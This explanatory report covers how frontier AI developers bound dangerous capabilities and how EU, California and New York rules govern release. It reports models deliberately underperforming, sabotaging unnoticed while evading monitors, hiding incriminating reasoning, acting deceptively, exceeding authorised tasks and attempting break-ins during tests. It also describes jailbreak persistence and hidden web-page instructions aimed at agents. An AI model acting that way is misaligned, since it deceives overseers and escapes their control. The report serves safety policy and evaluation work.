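Separating users in this way avoids part of the trade-off between the two errors. A request to turn a software flaw into a working attack may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from an engineer checking a repair. A filter that checks only the request has to block both or help both. If the developer knows who is asking, it can help only the engineer.

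The vetting also makes errors. It may reject a volunteer who maintains important software but has no employer to vouch for them, or accept a criminal with a convincing company. An attacker can also exploit an approved user by stealing a password or by hiding instructions in a web page that the user's AI agent reads. OpenAI reports that in its tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra. Failures fell from about 1 in 27 attacks to about 1 in 480, a large improvement that still leaves openings for someone who can attack many agents.

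### How often safeguards fail

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. If testers try a series of jailbreaks and all of them fail, the result supports only an upper bound on how often such prompts work, and only for the methods the testers tried. A model's failed attempts at a dangerous task are limited as evidence in the same way.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do even better. The system card therefore includes a harder test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it resists every attack within a given budget.

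These figures probably overstate how often a real attacker would succeed, because the jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the classifiers used in the finished product. If those classifiers stopped 90 percent of every kind of attack that got past the model, the combined failure rate would be 0.85 percent. However, a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the classifiers. If every attack that got past the model also got past the classifiers, the rate would remain 8.5 percent. To estimate q, the developer has to test the model and classifiers together.

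Much less information is available about legitimate requests that safeguards block. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, and most could easily be mistaken. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and the filters catch 95 percent of these but also trigger in 1 percent of other sessions. In a million sessions, they would stop 95 attempts and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate sessions, or about 105 for each attempt stopped. This may still be worthwhile if a successful attack would be terrible and each interruption lasts a minute.

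OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra gives fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor, without stating a rate, but the safeguards around the model may interrupt users more. Two days earlier, OpenAI had warned that these safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intends. They can slow or stop defensive security work, long tasks by AI agents, and even work that seems unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers who use Astra through the programming interface, the task stops.

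A safeguard can also weaken as the model improves. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, but found that Astra can control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a monitor will fail at the same rate on the next model.

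### When the filters were off

An estimate of how well a filter works applies only where the filter is running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its protection against biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record of flagged conversations to review.

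Anthropic had let its vendors choose the outside contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic accepts that, before April, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

A small gap in a filter's coverage can cancel out most of its benefit. Suppose a filter stops 99.9 percent of the harmful requests it checks, but 2 percent of harmful requests take a route where it doesn't run. About 2.1 percent then get through, 21 times the 0.1 percent the developer expects. If attackers learn about the route and all use it, every harmful request gets through.

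Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through these platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. This suggests little real misuse, though the search may have missed some. The red-teaming conversations could serve as a positive control, because the share that Sonnet 5 flagged would indicate how much harmful content it misses.

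In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low". After the disclosure, it revised that rating to "low", which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The rating changed because Anthropic had counted on a safeguard that was missing from part of its traffic, not because the February models were more capable than it had thought. The gap also undermined the precaution the company had taken with Claude Opus 4.

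Outsiders know about this lapse because Anthropic reported it. thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and gives the company credit for disclosing more than it had to. Other developers may have similar gaps that they haven't found or published. They can look for them with little effort by sending known harmful test requests through every route to a model, including those for staff and contractors, and checking that the filters respond.

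### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

Filters, vetting and monitoring work only if the developer runs the model. A developer that plans to publish the weights can only limit the model itself. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

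The model's score on the test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and persistence, which a developer cannot remove without making the model worse at other tasks.

For an upper bound, 90.5 percent is a better starting point than 81 because it shows what the model can do when its training includes the missing material, and someone with the weights could train it on similar material later. The attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before its release was meant to measure this kind of gain. Removing the material still helps against people who use the model without further training, and it makes anyone who does retrain it spend time and money. But against an attacker who can afford the extra training, q may be close to 1, and the developer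 must again apply the strict rule for a release without safeguards.

Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If someone now found a way to restore the lost hacking ability, Moonshot could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.

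thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, takes the position that frontier models with open weights are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. The argument is strong for a model near a threshold, and weaker for one well below it or one that adds little to what people can already download. Open weights also let outside researchers measure a model's ability by retraining it, but by then the developer can no longer use what they find to decide about release.

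### When the model itself is the problem

Limits on access work best when the danger comes from users. They help less if the model itself deceives people or exceeds its instructions, because carefully vetting a user, such as a hospital, does not protect that user from the model.

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical hacking ability, partly because that model had done well in similar tests. In OpenAI's simulated hacking tests, GPT-5.6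 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

Customers did not wait long for a successor, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But many people inside the leading companies doubt that this approach will keep working. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several also fear that executives will put profits first.

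The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't show what share of the staff agree with them, but their reasons match problems OpenAI has reported in its own tests. Reinforcement learning can teach models to get around safety rules when cheating earns a higher score, and the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning or give monitors a misleading version. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

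One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders only the models' output. The public has already benefited this way from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with help from an unreleased version of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not intend to release its stronger internal model, Model 2.

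Keeping the strongest models internal would prevent outsiders from misusing them directly, but it would not make them safe to develop. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A developer that keeps its strongest models to itself therefore still needs an upper bound on what they can do before it gives them access to its own systems.

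## What laws and outside testers require

Laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) specify which models need a release rule and require the developer to write, disclose and follow one. They leave most of the choices about the rule's threshold, confidence level and margin to the developer.

### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Lawmakers decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they can measure it before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk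 if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The developer of a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations therefore has to show that the extra duties should not apply to it, while the Commission has to show that they should apply to a model below the threshold.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed line produces more false clearances. Suppose Larch's developer used 8 × 10^25 operations, and efficiency triples every year. A model with the same ability would need about 2.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 0.9 × 10^25 a year after that, which would put it below the European line even though it was just as dangerous. The line can also restrict models needlessly, because a wasteful developer can exceed it with a weak model. A developer has a strong incentive to correct that error through a rebuttal, but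 little reason to draw attention to a dangerous model that falls below the line.

In July 2025, the European threshold still covered every frontier model, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than that, as the company's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That count includes training after the initial text-prediction stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

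IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a rule based only on a threshold of 10^26 training operations can miss capable models, and that it left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has recommended 10^25. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

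Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, could reflect some of the efficiency gains that compute misses. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. A model that became dangerous during that stage would have the same pretraining loss as before, so a limit on loss alone would also clear some dangerous models.

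### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act contains little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. That detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A signatory first writes down what risk it will accept. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. For each, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and forecasts when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies themselves decide how much risk is acceptable, but that fixing the criteria beforehand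 stops them from changing the acceptable level to suit a release. A company can still revise its criteria between releases, but it must record how and why, and give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models.

The company must then test the model with elicitation that at least matches what the attackers in its risk scenarios could do. Wallace and colleagues took this approach with gpt-oss. The elicitation must also minimise the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. Evaluators need suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It lists large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show that a test is sound, but sets no confidence level or minimum number of trials.

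Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is when the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model similar to one already judged safe. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on quick benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. This spares a company from repeating expensive tests on, for example, a smaller version of an existing model. But if both models score close to the maximum on a quick benchmark, equal scores do not show equal ability. The older model may also never have had a full assessment, because the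 Code accepts models already on the market before its publication in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. Companies must leave a wide enough margin for such uncertainty.

The Code also requires a safety margin in the main assessment. The margin must allow for improvements after the test, abilities the tests missed, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and attackers getting around safeguards. It must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify a size. If the threshold is 20 networks and the best estimate is 16, Larch's developer could argue for a bound of 18 or 26, but would have to justify its margin to the AI Office.

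The company may not proceed with developing, using or releasing the model unless it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to release the model, as it is under the stricter company policies.

However, the company itself decides whether its case for release is good enough. It must give the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, stating its reasons, its margins and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an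 interim one without delay.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, take a model off the market, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, and that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request.

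The regulator is small compared with the companies it oversees. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The regulator sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

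By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, and to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed.

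The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the Act's rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

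### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what thresholds they use and how they reduce the risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model above the compute threshold, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

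SB 53 sets no standard of evidence for clearing a model and does not forbid the release of a dangerous one. Larch's developer could rely on an upper bound of 18, one of 26, or none, as long as it described its approach truthfully and followed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

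This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. If a company promises to release a model only when a 95 percent upper bound is below 20 networks, anyone with the test results can check whether it kept the promise. The state would struggle to prove that a company violated a promise to "consider" the results "as appropriate".

New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It didn't quantify unreasonable risk, so courts would have had to interpret the term. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires developers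 to publish and follow their own frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations.

| | Standard of evidence | Power over release | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Risk acceptable under the company's own criteria, with a margin | Signatories must hold back a model that fails their criteria; the Commission can remove a model from the market | Assess the risk, justify the decision and report it |
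| California's SB 53 | None | No ban on dangerous releases | Publish and follow its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | None | No ban on dangerous releases | Publish and follow its own framework |

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, in some cases before release. It can compare rivals' models using the same tests, and can draw on government specialists in weapons and cyberattacks who may know things the companies don't. But the institute is not a regulator, and no British law requires a company to submit a model, so it negotiates with each company over what its testers can see and for how long.

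In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute's testers deep access, including non-public details of its biological safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which helped OpenAI strengthen the safeguards. Lack of time has limited the institute's testing more than lack of access. When the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. An upper bound based on such a short test should be loose.

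The institute cannot stop a release. If it found that Larch could break into 25 networks, the developer could still release the model without violating any British law on AI testing, though ignoring such a warning would embarrass the company if the public learned of it. The EU's AI Office can compel access to a model and remove it from the market, but it has much less testing experience than the institute.

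Companies can also give private testers more access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could then check the measurements behind a risk report, which METR could not do when it reviewed the company's August report. But companies can end these voluntary arrangements.

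### How the companies' frameworks scored

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rely on developers' own frameworks, so they can require little more than developers promise in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

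The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice found among the twelve.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
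| Analysis and evaluation: acceptable risk and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and several measured their risk against their competitors' risk. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

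The study measures what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. It gives credit for having a commitment without assessing whether the commitment would work, and the scoring is partly subjective. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they conclude that outsiders can rarely use the frameworks to predict a company's decision or to check afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

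### Whether the law should fix a standard of proof

These scores are one argument for a binding standard. Without one, the developer sets its own standard of evidence and judges whether it has met that standard. Independent audits would help. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62 to 87 percent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before deployment would reduce the risk, and 98 percent thought such audits were technically feasible. But auditors who can apply only the company's own criteria can do little if those criteria are too weak.

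The opposing argument is that nobody knows how to write a good standard yet. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how the benchmarks that could once put an upper limit on a model's capabilities are running out. METR's results for Claude Mythos 5 supported no upper bound, so they could not have met a law requiring a 95 percent upper bound below some level of software skill, however high that level was. Such a law would have blocked the model whether or not it was dangerous, and would have tempted the developer to look for a narrower test that did produce a bound.

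A number in a statute can also become outdated before the legislature revisits it. California's compute threshold, the most precise number in its law, was failing to cover some frontier models within a year of taking effect. A required confidence level would become outdated more slowly, but a developer could meet even a 99 percent requirement by running more trials of an unsound test.

The SaferAI scores suggest that immature science explains only part of the problem. A company that adopted every best practice would still score only 39 percent on analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds and bounds, so a law that fixed those thresholds and bounds now would go beyond what any company has worked out. The gap between the median score and the best-practice score is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and companies can appoint a risk officer or involve their auditors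 without new science.

Lawmakers could start by regulating the testing procedure, requiring every developer to state its confidence level, the number of trials and successes, the attacker it assumed, and the results of its positive controls. They could also put the burden of proof on the developer, as the European Code does, and let a regulator set and update the thresholds. A vague framework would then no longer protect a company from fines. The regulator would need enough skilled evaluators to repeat some of the tests, which would be a lot of work for a unit of 36 people.
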